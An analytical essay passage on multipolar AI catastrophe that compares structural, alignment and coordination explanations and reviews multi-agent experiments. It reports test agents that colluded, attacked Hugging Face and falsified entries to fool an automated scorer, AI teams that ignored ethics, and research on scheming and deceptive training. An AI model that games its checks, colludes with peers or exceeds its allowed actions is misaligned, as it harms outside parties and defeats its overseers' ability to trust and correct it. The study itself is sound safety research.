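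A structural explanation can also apply inside a single company. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) warns that AI developers may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, through organizational habits like those that preceded earlier technological disasters. A company could complete all its safety evaluations and still drift, because the habits affect how people carry out the evaluations. Changing the whole company might prevent a disaster even if replacing one engineer would make no difference. Whether "one agent" could have prevented a harm therefore depends on whether the agent is a person or an organization.

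Clarke later lost confidence in sorting risks into categories. Replying to Krueger's criticism of the 2022 post, he wrote that the categories mostly introduced an unnecessary and confusing abstraction. In his view, things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three. Each risk could be labeled by the cause that was mostly responsible, but he found it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

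### Three counterfactual tests

The labels become easier to compare if each is tied to a particular change in the story. Three changes are useful.

1. **Change one agent.** One person behaves differently, or one AI system gets better aims or controls, and everyone else carries on as before. If the catastrophe still happens, and it arose from the way the parties interacted, it is structural in Shah and colleagues' sense.
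2. **Align every AI system.** Each system tries to do what its own principal wants, but the principals remain rivals. If this prevents the catastrophe, it was an alignment failure.
3. **Change the incentives and leave the agents alone.** A treaty, a penalty or a new way of settling disputes alters what the parties gain from each choice, but not what the people or the machines want. If this prevents the catastrophe, the incentives were among its causes. If all the parties would have preferred the new arrangement and could have reached it, the catastrophe was also a coordination failure.

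The definition of structural risk needs its condition about interaction. Suppose ten unconnected AI systems each decide to poison the same reservoir. Stopping any one of them would not save the town, but the harm comes from ten separate faults, not from interaction among the systems.

Changing one agent does not prevent the Production Web. If one company's software were perfectly aligned, the other companies would still use up the farmland and water. But if every company ran copies of the same software, a single correction could align them all. Critch rules this out by having competing firms sell different variants.

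Aligning every system would prevent the ending if Christiano is right that aligned companies would keep their shareholders alive. Changing the incentives might work too. A binding agreement to keep the check-ins would let directors correct their systems, as long as the systems had not learned to satisfy the directors while doing something else.

The Production Web can therefore be both a structural risk and an alignment failure. Critch's doubts about aligning a particular system and the objection from Kosoy and Christiano can both be correct, because he imagined changing one system and they imagined changing all of them. This distinction does not settle another disagreement between Critch and Christiano, about how much competition would hurt companies that looked after people.

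The Flash War gives almost the opposite results. If Country A's detector had worked that day, the war would not have started, and in the version with human officers, one officer who doubted the reading might have prevented it. Shah and colleagues' definition, read literally, excludes this war from structural risk. But in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch suggested that Zwetsloot and Dafoe might call the war's background condition a structural risk, because the two countries deeply distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate.

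Preventing one war, however, can leave the danger of war in place. Suppose each country's detector has a 1% chance every year of raising a false alarm that starts a war. The chance of war within 50 years is about 63%. Making one country's detector perfect reduces this only to about 39%. Making both detectors ten times more reliable reduces it to about 10%, while an agreement to wait for confirmation could remove nearly all of the danger from false alarms. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, distinguishes a loss from a hazard, the condition that can lead to it. In the Flash War, the hazard is the pair of retaliation policies, which remains after engineers repair the detector.

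Neither country can easily remove the hazard alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from fighting at machine speed. A government with this policy may be sincerely reluctant and still build the weapons as soon as it believes its rival has them.

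Aligning every AI system would not prevent the Flash War as Critch describes it, because the detectors are already trying to do what their governments want and one of them misreads the evidence. Aligned advisers might persuade the governments to give up automatic retaliation, as Shulman would expect, but then the new policy, not better motives in the detectors, would prevent the war.

| Case | Change one agent | Align every AI system | Change the incentives |
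|---|---|---|---|
| Production Web | Still happens | Does not happen, if Christiano is right | Does not happen, if check-ins work |
| Flash War | This war does not happen, but the danger remains | Still happens | Does not happen |
| Christiano's story | Still happens | Does not happen | May only be delayed |
| Bob's business AI | Still happens | Probably does not happen | Does not happen, but Bob objects |

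In Grace's example, a businessman named Bob knowingly buys an AI strategist. Grace defines misuse as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted, misalignment as one that the AI wanted but its creators did not, and accident as one that those in power did not want but that happened through error. The example fits all three definitions, and she considers it a natural way for an economy to destroy the future. If Bob alone refused the software, other owners would still buy it. If the software were aligned, it would presumably use its resources for something the owners valued, although people who owned nothing might still lose. Lawmakers could also have made the software unprofitable, against Bob's wishes.

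### Causes that are jointly necessary

Shah considered a similar overlap when he reviewed Critch's and Christiano's stories in 2021. He thought that alignment failure and coordination failure each made the stories much more plausible, and that the stories would no longer be very plausible if either failure were eliminated or made much less severe. Critch agreed.

If a catastrophe requires both an alignment failure and a coordination failure, completely fixing either one would prevent it. This seems to conflict with Critch's statement that work on the preferences of AI systems and work on competitive pressure are both "arguably necessary", but people may not be able to fix either problem completely. Suppose each failure has an 80% chance of occurring, independently of the other, and catastrophe follows whenever both occur. The risk is then 64%. Halving the chance of an alignment failure reduces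 the risk to 32%, and halving the chance of a coordination failure as well reduces it to 16%. Either kind of work helps by itself, but someone who considers a 32% risk intolerable would want both.

### Dividing the credit

Clarke doubted that anyone could say what it means for a disaster to be mostly due to one cause. In his earlier discussion with Christiano, Critch had proposed using the Shapley value to define "mostly because of". He used the phrase when he said he expected that if humanity kept its place in the world, this would be mostly because of technical progress on bargaining, cooperation and governance.

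The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the credit for a joint result among its contributors. The calculation adds the contributors one at a time and records how much each improves the result. Each contributor's credit is its average improvement over all possible orders of adding them.

With two contributors, alignment and coordination, there are only two orders. Let *v* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If alignment arrives first, it raises the chance from *v*(neither) to *v*(alignment). If it arrives second, it raises the chance from *v*(coordination) to *v*(both). The credit is therefore:

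credit to alignment = ½ × [*v*(alignment) − *v*(neither)] + ½ × [*v*(both) − *v*(coordination)]

The credit to coordination has the same form with the two contributors exchanged. The table shows three invented cases, with credit in percentage points.

| Case | Neither | Alignment only | Coordination only | Both | Credit to alignment | Credit to coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 | 50 |
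| Safety requires both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| Alignment helps more | 10% | 70% | 40% | 90% | 55 | 25 |

Alignment gets half the credit on average whether either contributor is enough for safety or both are required. If either is enough, alignment gets full credit when it arrives first and none when it arrives second. If both are required, the reverse is true. But when either is enough, people should choose whichever is easier and can ignore the other, whereas when both are required, solving one problem achieves nothing until someone solves the other. Equal credit therefore does not show where an extra year of work would do most good.

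The division of credit also depends on how one counts contributors. Suppose that either alignment or coordination would be enough for safety, and that coordination means a treaty requiring both the United States and China. If each government counts as a separate contributor, the three contributors can arrive in six possible orders. Alignment makes the difference in the four orders where it arrives before the treaty is complete, so it gets two-thirds of the credit and each government gets one-sixth. Coordination's total falls from half to a third, although only the counting has changed. If safety instead requires alignment and both governments, each of the three gets a third, and coordination's total rises from half to two-thirds. In that second case, someone who wanted to credit survival mostly to coordination could do so just by counting the governments separately.

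In the last case in the table, alignment raises the chance of safety by 60 points if it comes first and by 50 if it comes second, so its credit is 55. Coordination raises it by 30 if it comes first and by 20 if it comes second, so its credit is 25. The credits add up to 80 points, the whole improvement from 10% to 90%, and alignment gets more than two-thirds of them.

Coordination could still be the better thing to work on. Suppose people have an 80% chance of solving alignment anyway, because companies want systems that do what they are told, and only a 20% chance of solving coordination. If the two are independent, the overall chance of safety is 62.4%. A research programme that raised the chance of solving alignment to 81% would add 0.58 percentage points to this, while a programme of the same cost that raised the chance of solving coordination to 25% would add 1.1. But if the coordination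 programme raised that chance only to 22%, it would add 0.44 points, less than the alignment programme.

These figures also assume that success at one task does not affect the other. Shulman and Kosoy expected aligned AI systems to help people cooperate. If they were right, alignment research is worth more than calculated. A treaty that slowed the race would give researchers more time to solve alignment, so coordination would also be worth more.

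## What experiments and incidents with groups of AI agents show

The arguments so far rely on stories and invented payoffs, but researchers have begun to put groups of real AI systems into comparable situations. Most of these systems are language model agents, which use tools, send messages and work on a task over many steps. The experiments test Großmann's claim that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole. If aligned parts always made an aligned whole, developers could test each model alone and rely on the result wherever people used that model.

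### One agent compared with a team

The most direct test is to compare one copy of a model with a team of copies on the same job. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 tasks and five models in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. In ten tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these scenarios on enforcement actions by US federal agencies, so each client wanted something that a real company had allegedly pursued by unlawful means. In the other two, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles and could gain views by promoting misinformation. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and could save money by leaving sick people untreated.

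The main results are for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1. Teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals earned full marks, but without refusals the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters, who did not know whether a team had written a proposal, also rated the teams lower, at 0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. These raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and agreed only moderately with the AI grader.

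Transcripts of the teams' work suggest that this happened partly because agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections or web searches, contributed to a proposal without considering whether it was ethical. An agent working alone saw the whole plan and always considered its ethics. Some team members objected by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague did so, even though it had built a more balanced algorithm itself.

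The structure of the organization made little difference across 90 sampled consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, but the choice of model made a large difference. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on a scale from 0 to 1 shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task, because the newer model made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, although one scored poorly on ethics even alone and the other struggled to follow the teams' procedures. So a group can behave worse than its members would alone, but not every group does. Shen and colleagues designed every task so that ethics and business would conflict, so we can't tell from their results how often ordinary teams go wrong.

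### Giving one agent responsibility

A follow-up again found large gaps in some newer models. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) repeated the two software tasks with five Claude models, using teams of one project manager and eight coders. In the sepsis task, the program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but it could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated only 27 of those patients, the minimum needed to reach 95%, and discharged everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

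Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's, so they missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted these results by testing a single agent, or by testing a team on only one of the tasks.

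Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which bystanders each leave an emergency to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice harm, and to fix the harm they noticed. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because trying to fix missed cases is nearly the same as catching them. In the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

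Changing the teams gave better evidence. A group chat and several kinds of peer review did not reliably help. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program also failed in the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a safety document for the team. Teams organized this way matched single agents in the sepsis task and came close in the news task, except for the Opus 4.6 teams, which still fell 8 points short in the news task.

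Whoever writes the team's instructions could therefore prevent most of this harm. Because one person could prevent it, the harm would not count as a structural risk under Shah and colleagues' definition, even though it came from interaction among agents. The remedy gives one agent a new job and changes the rules for the others, without changing any model's training. Neither study tested whether training models specifically for teamwork would also close the gap.

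It is also debatable whether the teams in the sepsis task were misaligned. The instructions set two goals that no program could meet together, and a team that saves money meets one of them. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard because it shows how an aligned decision-maker with all the information would handle the conflict. Under Großmann's rule, someone would have to state beforehand which goal took priority.

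### Agents that share a resource

The agents in those teams worked for one client towards a common goal, which should be an easy case for cooperation. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (July 2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues gave each agent its own interests. Four copies of a model each managed electricity for a different user. Each user needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night and had 7.25 kWh to spare from the day, so each was 2.75 kWh short and the four together were 11 kWh short. They could draw on a shared reserve that held up to 60 kWh and started half full. Like a fish stock, the reserve recovered fastest when half full and could not recover by itself once empty.

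The researchers told each agent to keep its own service going throughout the run. They warned the agents that heavy use of the reserve could reduce capacity for everyone later, but never asked them to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken. Each run lasted 24 rounds, though the agents did not know this.

The main comparison varied only how fast the reserve could recover, with a maximum of 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round. In the first two conditions, where recovery could cover the shortfall, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the reserve at or very near a sustainable level. In the last two, all three ran it down. With the slowest recovery, the reserve became effectively empty in 29 of 30 runs. The agents themselves bore the consequences, as at least 93% of the backup electricity they had to take from the grid came in the second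 half of the run.

This resembles Großmann's overfished lake, but selfishness alone doesn't explain the result, because patient selfish users would have done better. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four selfish but competent users would do. If each user values service in any round at 95% of its value one round earlier, service ten rounds away counts for about 60% as much as service now, and the users preserve the reserve without any agreement. At 90% per round, service ten rounds away counts for about 35%, and the users drain the reserve much as the models did. The calculation considers only users who follow fixed proportions, so it supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it.

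Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the outcome both a coordination failure and a "system-level alignment failure", meaning that individually harmless actions combined into avoidable harm. The second label applies the outcome test to the whole group, so it doesn't establish that any agent had the wrong aim. In Christiano's sense, an agent that tries to maintain its service and misjudges how the reserve recovers is aligned but mistaken. The researchers acknowledge that poor planning, a partial understanding of the recovery rule or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the result. When the models reasoned for longer, Gemini's average shortfall below the sustainable level fell by more than three-quarters, but GPT's and Grok's did not improve.

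In principle, one agent could have saved the reserve in the slowest condition by no longer drawing on it. The other three would then have been short by a combined 8.25 kWh per round, less than the 9.17 kWh the reserve could regain. But the others might have taken more, and one user would have borne the whole burden. Making all four agents more patient would also have worked, if the calculation is right. The experiment tested neither change. It also left out communication and governance, so it can't show whether the agents would have agreed on a limit or obeyed one.

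Finding out would require researchers to change the rules while keeping the agents the same, as Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Agentic Microphysics*. They argue that watching a group can reveal a harmful pattern without showing which condition produced it. They cite research on simulated markets which suggests that instructing models not to collude may fail when collusion is profitable, but that externally enforced rules can reduce it. This fits the game between the two boards, where a penalty changed the best choice but good advice did not.

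### Training models to win an audience

In the energy experiment, the models had finished training before the agents interacted. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined whether competition can make a model misaligned during training. If it can, one case may fit two labels, because the incentive to compete would be a cause of the alignment failure.

El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message, and an audience of 20 people, all played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

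The study compared the trained models with the same models before training, using new products, candidates and stories. Another AI model checked the messages for harmful content, and the table shows the share it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Type of harmful content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% to 1.27% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% to 29.87% | 23.02% to 24.97% |
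| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% to 7.23% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% to 1.86% | 0.98% to 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% to 4.79% | 7.78% to 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although El and Zou had explicitly told the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but in the detailed results these figures come from different models. The vote share gain is Llama's, while the disinformation rise is Qwen's, and Qwen gained only 2.4 points of vote share under the same training.

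Deception also explains little of the success in sales. After text feedback, Llama beat its untrained version in about 559 of every 1,000 sales contests, 59 more than an even split. Human buyers also preferred its pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. But only about 3 more pitches in every 1,000 contained a misrepresentation, so unless the checker missed many others, nearly all of the improvement must have come from something else. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Deception may have mattered more in Qwen's posts, where disinformation rose by 31 posts per 1,000 and wins by 75.

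The results give some support to both Critch and Christiano. Training for competitive success produced behaviour that the models' instructions forbade, as Critch would expect. But a seller that removed the deceptive pitches could apparently have kept almost all of the advantage, which fits Christiano's view that good behaviour need not mean a large competitive disadvantage. The seller might still not remove them, because the public usually bears the harm, as El and Zou note.

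The experiment also involves less competition than a real market. The same model wrote both versions, and no rival company took anyone's customers. A monopolist who trained a model to please an audience might get the same result. The main comparison is with an untrained model, so it doesn't show whether the effect comes from learning from winning messages or from further training in general. A control group trained on randomly chosen messages would help distinguish the two.

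If one company refused to train its model in this way, only its own model would avoid the change. Telling all the models to be truthful did not work. A training method that penalized falsehoods or a fine for deceptive advertising might have worked, but El and Zou's main experiments tested neither. The fine could be modest if deception gains sellers as little as it did in Llama's sales pitches. If every seller trained its model, each would again win about half its contests, but the extra deception would remain. The sellers would then also have a coordination failure if the deception harmed them, for example by reducing their customers' trust.

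### The attack on Hugging Face

All these experiments took place in small simulated worlds, and the researchers' prompts may have caused some of the results. The energy agents, for instance, had instructions to protect only their own service. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review, found that evidence from deployed systems is limited. One incident in which agents did real damage is documented in unusual detail, although it began in a test.

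In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and intended each to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact what they published.

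The trouble usually started with agents whose tasks were impossible because of flaws in the test. They looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. They recognized that it was outside their task and unethical. Großmann quotes one that noted this but decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

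Besides setting an example, some peers handed out assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. The agents' cooperation was collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense, so calling it a coordination failure among them would be misleading.

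Großmann notes that METR treats the attack as a "misalignment incident". The label fits because, unlike in the energy experiment, many decisions were wrong by a standard set in advance. The instructions allowed only one approach to each task, and the agents knowingly abandoned it. The label also fits Christiano's narrow definition, because the agents knew that this was unwanted. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified entries as small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not humans, which makes this a borderline example of scheming.

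The label doesn't explain why hundreds of agents made the same wrong decision within hours. People had given many of them impossible tasks and run them on shared infrastructure where they could find each other. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases, which might explain why they acted on requests from strangers. Someone who investigated only the agents' motives would miss these conditions and might retrain the model without fixing the test.

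One agent's refusal did not stop the attack, and another would probably have made little difference unless it had come from one of the few agents that coordinated the rest. But about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal research model, so better training of that model would have changed nearly every participant. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the attack therefore looks like a structural risk if "one system" means one running copy, but not if it means the model.

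If every agent had kept to its assigned task, there would have been no attack. Changing the conditions, for example by removing the impossible tasks or properly isolating the agents, might also have prevented it, but METR did not test this. The agreed scope of its investigation excluded how training had produced the behaviour and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Shen and colleagues compared teams with single agents, but METR did not compare these agents with agents that had the same tasks and never found a peer, so it is unclear how many would have attacked an outside company alone.

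The incident differs from a multipolar catastrophe because one company, OpenAI, had launched all the agents and had the authority to stop them. In the Production Web, no company could end the process by switching off its own systems.

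## Whether the incoherence of AI scheming makes these catastrophes less likely

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours. But in some realistic tests, AI systems have hardly ever schemed unless researchers pushed them towards it, which could support an optimistic argument that multipolar catastrophes are less likely.

1. A catastrophe requires an AI system to pursue one harmful goal across many separate tasks, conversations and settings.
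2. Real AI systems scheme inconsistently. A system may deceive its overseers in one setting and behave well in the next.
3. Systems like these are therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Premise 1 concerns goal consistency, and in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) thought that the usual fear of misalignment depends on it. In the standard example, a paperclip company's AI overthrows governments to make more paperclips, which it could do only if it were "supercoherent", with everything it did serving one goal. Humans are clever and still undermine their own plans, so a very intelligent AI might too. A commenter on the essay denied that most work on AI risk assumes that much coherence, and was planning for AI systems about as disorganized as people, at least at first.

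The evidence for premise 2 includes *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, which gave agents chances to scheme in four realistic settings where scheming would help them preserve themselves or acquire resources. According to Elstner, the agents almost never schemed without special prompting, and the highest rate was 3%, for one model in one setting. Prompts designed to make agents more goal-directed could produce high rates, but text from the prompts of real products rarely did. *SchemeArena*, by Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), likewise found that giving agents an explicit long-term goal increased scheming more than any other factor it varied.

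These results show that scheming depends on the setting, not that it is random. A system that schemed every time its instructions contained a long-term goal would be quite predictable. If a whole industry gave such systems long-term goals, as companies competing for growth might, scheming that appeared only in some laboratory settings could become common across the economy. Incoherence in the strict sense means that a system fails differently on repeated attempts at the same task, and measuring it requires a different kind of experiment.

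### Bias and variance in AI errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran that kind of experiment. Sohl-Dickstein was the senior author. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

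Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. A model that always answers B has an error incoherence of 0. Another model answers A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. If a chosen option counts as 1 and the others as 0, its average answer is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0). The squared distance from this average to the correct answer is 0.375, and the squared distance from individual answers to the average is 0.625 on average. These add up to a total error of 1, and the error incoherence is the second distance's share of that total, or 62.5%. The main results use a different measure of distance, but Hägele and colleagues report that squared error gave similar results.

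The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and multiple-choice questions about risky behaviour such as resisting shutdown. The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take more reasoning, they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Long attempts were about as accurate as short ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

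Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

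Hägele and colleagues took this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AIs pursuing goals nobody trained them to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They thought researchers should worry relatively more about developers training systems towards badly chosen goals, but they did not conclude that AI is safe.

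### Disputes about the study

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected to the paper's use of the word "incoherence". The word ordinarily suggests an agent that can't carry out a plan, but under the paper's definition even a model that is right 99.9% of the time is highly incoherent if its few mistakes vary. RobertM imagined a powerful model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its near-total incoherence should reassure anyone. One of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

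Sohl-Dickstein conceded that the blog post about the paper had been sloppy but defended the paper. He argued that RobertM's imaginary model would be much less dangerous than one with a large bias, because any wrong goals it pursued would differ between copies and change over time. This is a fair answer if the danger comes from one system carrying out a long plan, but it is less helpful if many systems' small errors add up to a catastrophe.

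RobertM expected a deceptive schemer to look friendly and incoherent while researchers were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein answered that scheming counts as bias, because a schemer consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. That is true by definition, but an experiment can detect only the bias that a model shows during it. A schemer that answered test questions honestly would show none, so a low measured bias can't rule out scheming.

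RobertM thought the results on model size were mixed and leaned towards larger models being more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that more intelligent systems were clearly more incoherent in two of the three comparisons. One involved the bowl-shaped function, and the other was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations by intelligence and coherence. Neither comparison provides much evidence about how large language models fail at real work.

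Even the finding that models are more inconsistent when they reason for longer has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. The extra inconsistency might then come from the questions rather than from a tendency of the models to become less coherent as they reason.

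David Johnston, defending the study in the comments on RobertM's post, said it might still matter because some researchers expect an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its aims do. Such a system should fail consistently, because it would competently pursue the wrong thing. Varied failures count against this expectation, though Johnston called them "extremely weak evidence" about confusion and scheming in much more capable systems. That seems about right. The study modestly supports premise 2 for the models it tested, but none of its experiments followed an agent's aims over months of work.

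### Which catastrophes need a consistent goal

Even if premise 2 is true, the argument fails wherever a catastrophe doesn't need an AI with a consistent harmful goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists persistence and strategic competence among the conditions for a catastrophe that an autonomous AI causes by itself. It adds that failures due to competition may depend more on incentives and on how people deploy AI. The table applies this distinction to the main scenarios, with a takeover by one scheming AI for comparison.

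| Scenario | Harmful goal? | Concealment? | Goal consistency? | Reliable competence? | Cooperation among AIs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scheming AI takes over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Production Web 1a–1c | Indifference to people is enough | No | Competition can supply it | Yes | Trade only |
| Production Web 1d | Indifference is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flash War | No | No | No | No | No |
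| Christiano's story | Yes, to look good in hindsight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Collusion against people | Indifference is enough | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In versions 1a to 1c of the Production Web, the persistence discussed in premise 1 can come from competition instead of from inside an AI. Suppose one company's management software stops pursuing production for a month. Rivals fill the orders the company misses, so total production hardly changes, and the company either fixes its software or shrinks. The economy can therefore move steadily in one direction even though no system in it has a steady aim, provided that enough of the systems do productive work most of the time.

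Version 1d is different because the software-run organizations need a strategy that lasts more than a year. Besides running their secret news sites, they give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. When one organization brokers a nuclear disarmament deal, armed drones visit some heads of state to pressure them to comply. Three organizations later divide the Earth among themselves to avoid a war. An organization that forgot its plan halfway through, or revealed it to a journalist, would give governments a chance to respond. The incoherence objection is therefore a good reason to think version 1d is less likely than the slower versions.

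Collusion also depends on each AI system continuing to cooperate. Two pricing algorithms that keep prices high must each forgo the profit from undercutting the other, round after round. If one of them cuts its price at random, the other may do the same and start a price war, which is good for customers. Random behavior could likewise disrupt collusion between AI systems working together against the societies they belonged to.

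In the Flash War, incoherence makes the catastrophe more likely, because a detector that fails unpredictably is harder to correct than one that always makes the same mistake. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* also mentions a slow war in which both sides reluctantly keep building lethal robots until nobody is left. Distrust between the governments keeps that war going, so it can continue even if the robots have no goals beyond their orders.

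### Misaligned companies without a plot

The objection regains some force if Christiano is right that the companies' AI systems must be misaligned for the Production Web to end in extinction. The shareholders die only if system after system neglects them for years. If the neglect were random, some companies would sometimes secure farmland and clean water for people, and some of them might survive.

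A bias that all the systems share would remove this hope, and it could arise without any hidden plan. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts. One is the gap between a model's average behavior and what its developers trained it to do. The other is the gap between what they trained it to do and what they wanted. The researchers believe the second gap was negligible in their experiments, where the correct answers were clear. But they worry that it would dominate wherever developers train capable models on badly specified goals, because the other sources of error shrink as models improve. Critch's companies, which train their software to be productive, would be such a case. As the software improved, it would more reliably pursue production and neglect people.

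There is some evidence that different models share errors. Hägele and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' mistakes become more alike as the models grow more capable. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (De la Gueronniere, 2026) reports on 18 models that attempted about 1,000 business tasks. Their failures were stable across repeated runs and common to many models, rather than random. The report comes from Toloka, a company promoting its own benchmark, so it needs independent confirmation. Misunderstanding a business task is also very different from letting shareholders starve. But the results make it unsafe to assume that errors in an economy full of AI systems would cancel out.

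### How small biases add up

A calculation with invented numbers shows what happens when agents' errors don't cancel out. Suppose each AI agent decides how much of some resource to take from people, and the right amount is 0. Each agent's error is a bias of 0.01 in the harmful direction plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For a single agent, bias² is 0.0001 and the variance is 1, so bias makes up only 0.01% of the squared error. Someone watching this agent would see it err in the harmful direction 50.4% of the time and would probably conclude that its errors had no direction.

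Averaging over many agents leaves the bias unchanged but divides the variance by the number of agents.

| Number of agents | Bias² | Variance of the average | Bias as a share of squared error | Chance that the average is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01% | 50.4% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 50% | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 99% | Almost 100% |

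A million agents that each look almost perfectly incoherent therefore have an almost perfectly consistent combined effect. Hägele and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They suggest averaging as a way to make AI more coherent, but note that it is often impractical when actions are irreversible. In an economy, nobody would have to average the agents' actions deliberately, because prices, land use and pollution already reflect the sum of many decisions.

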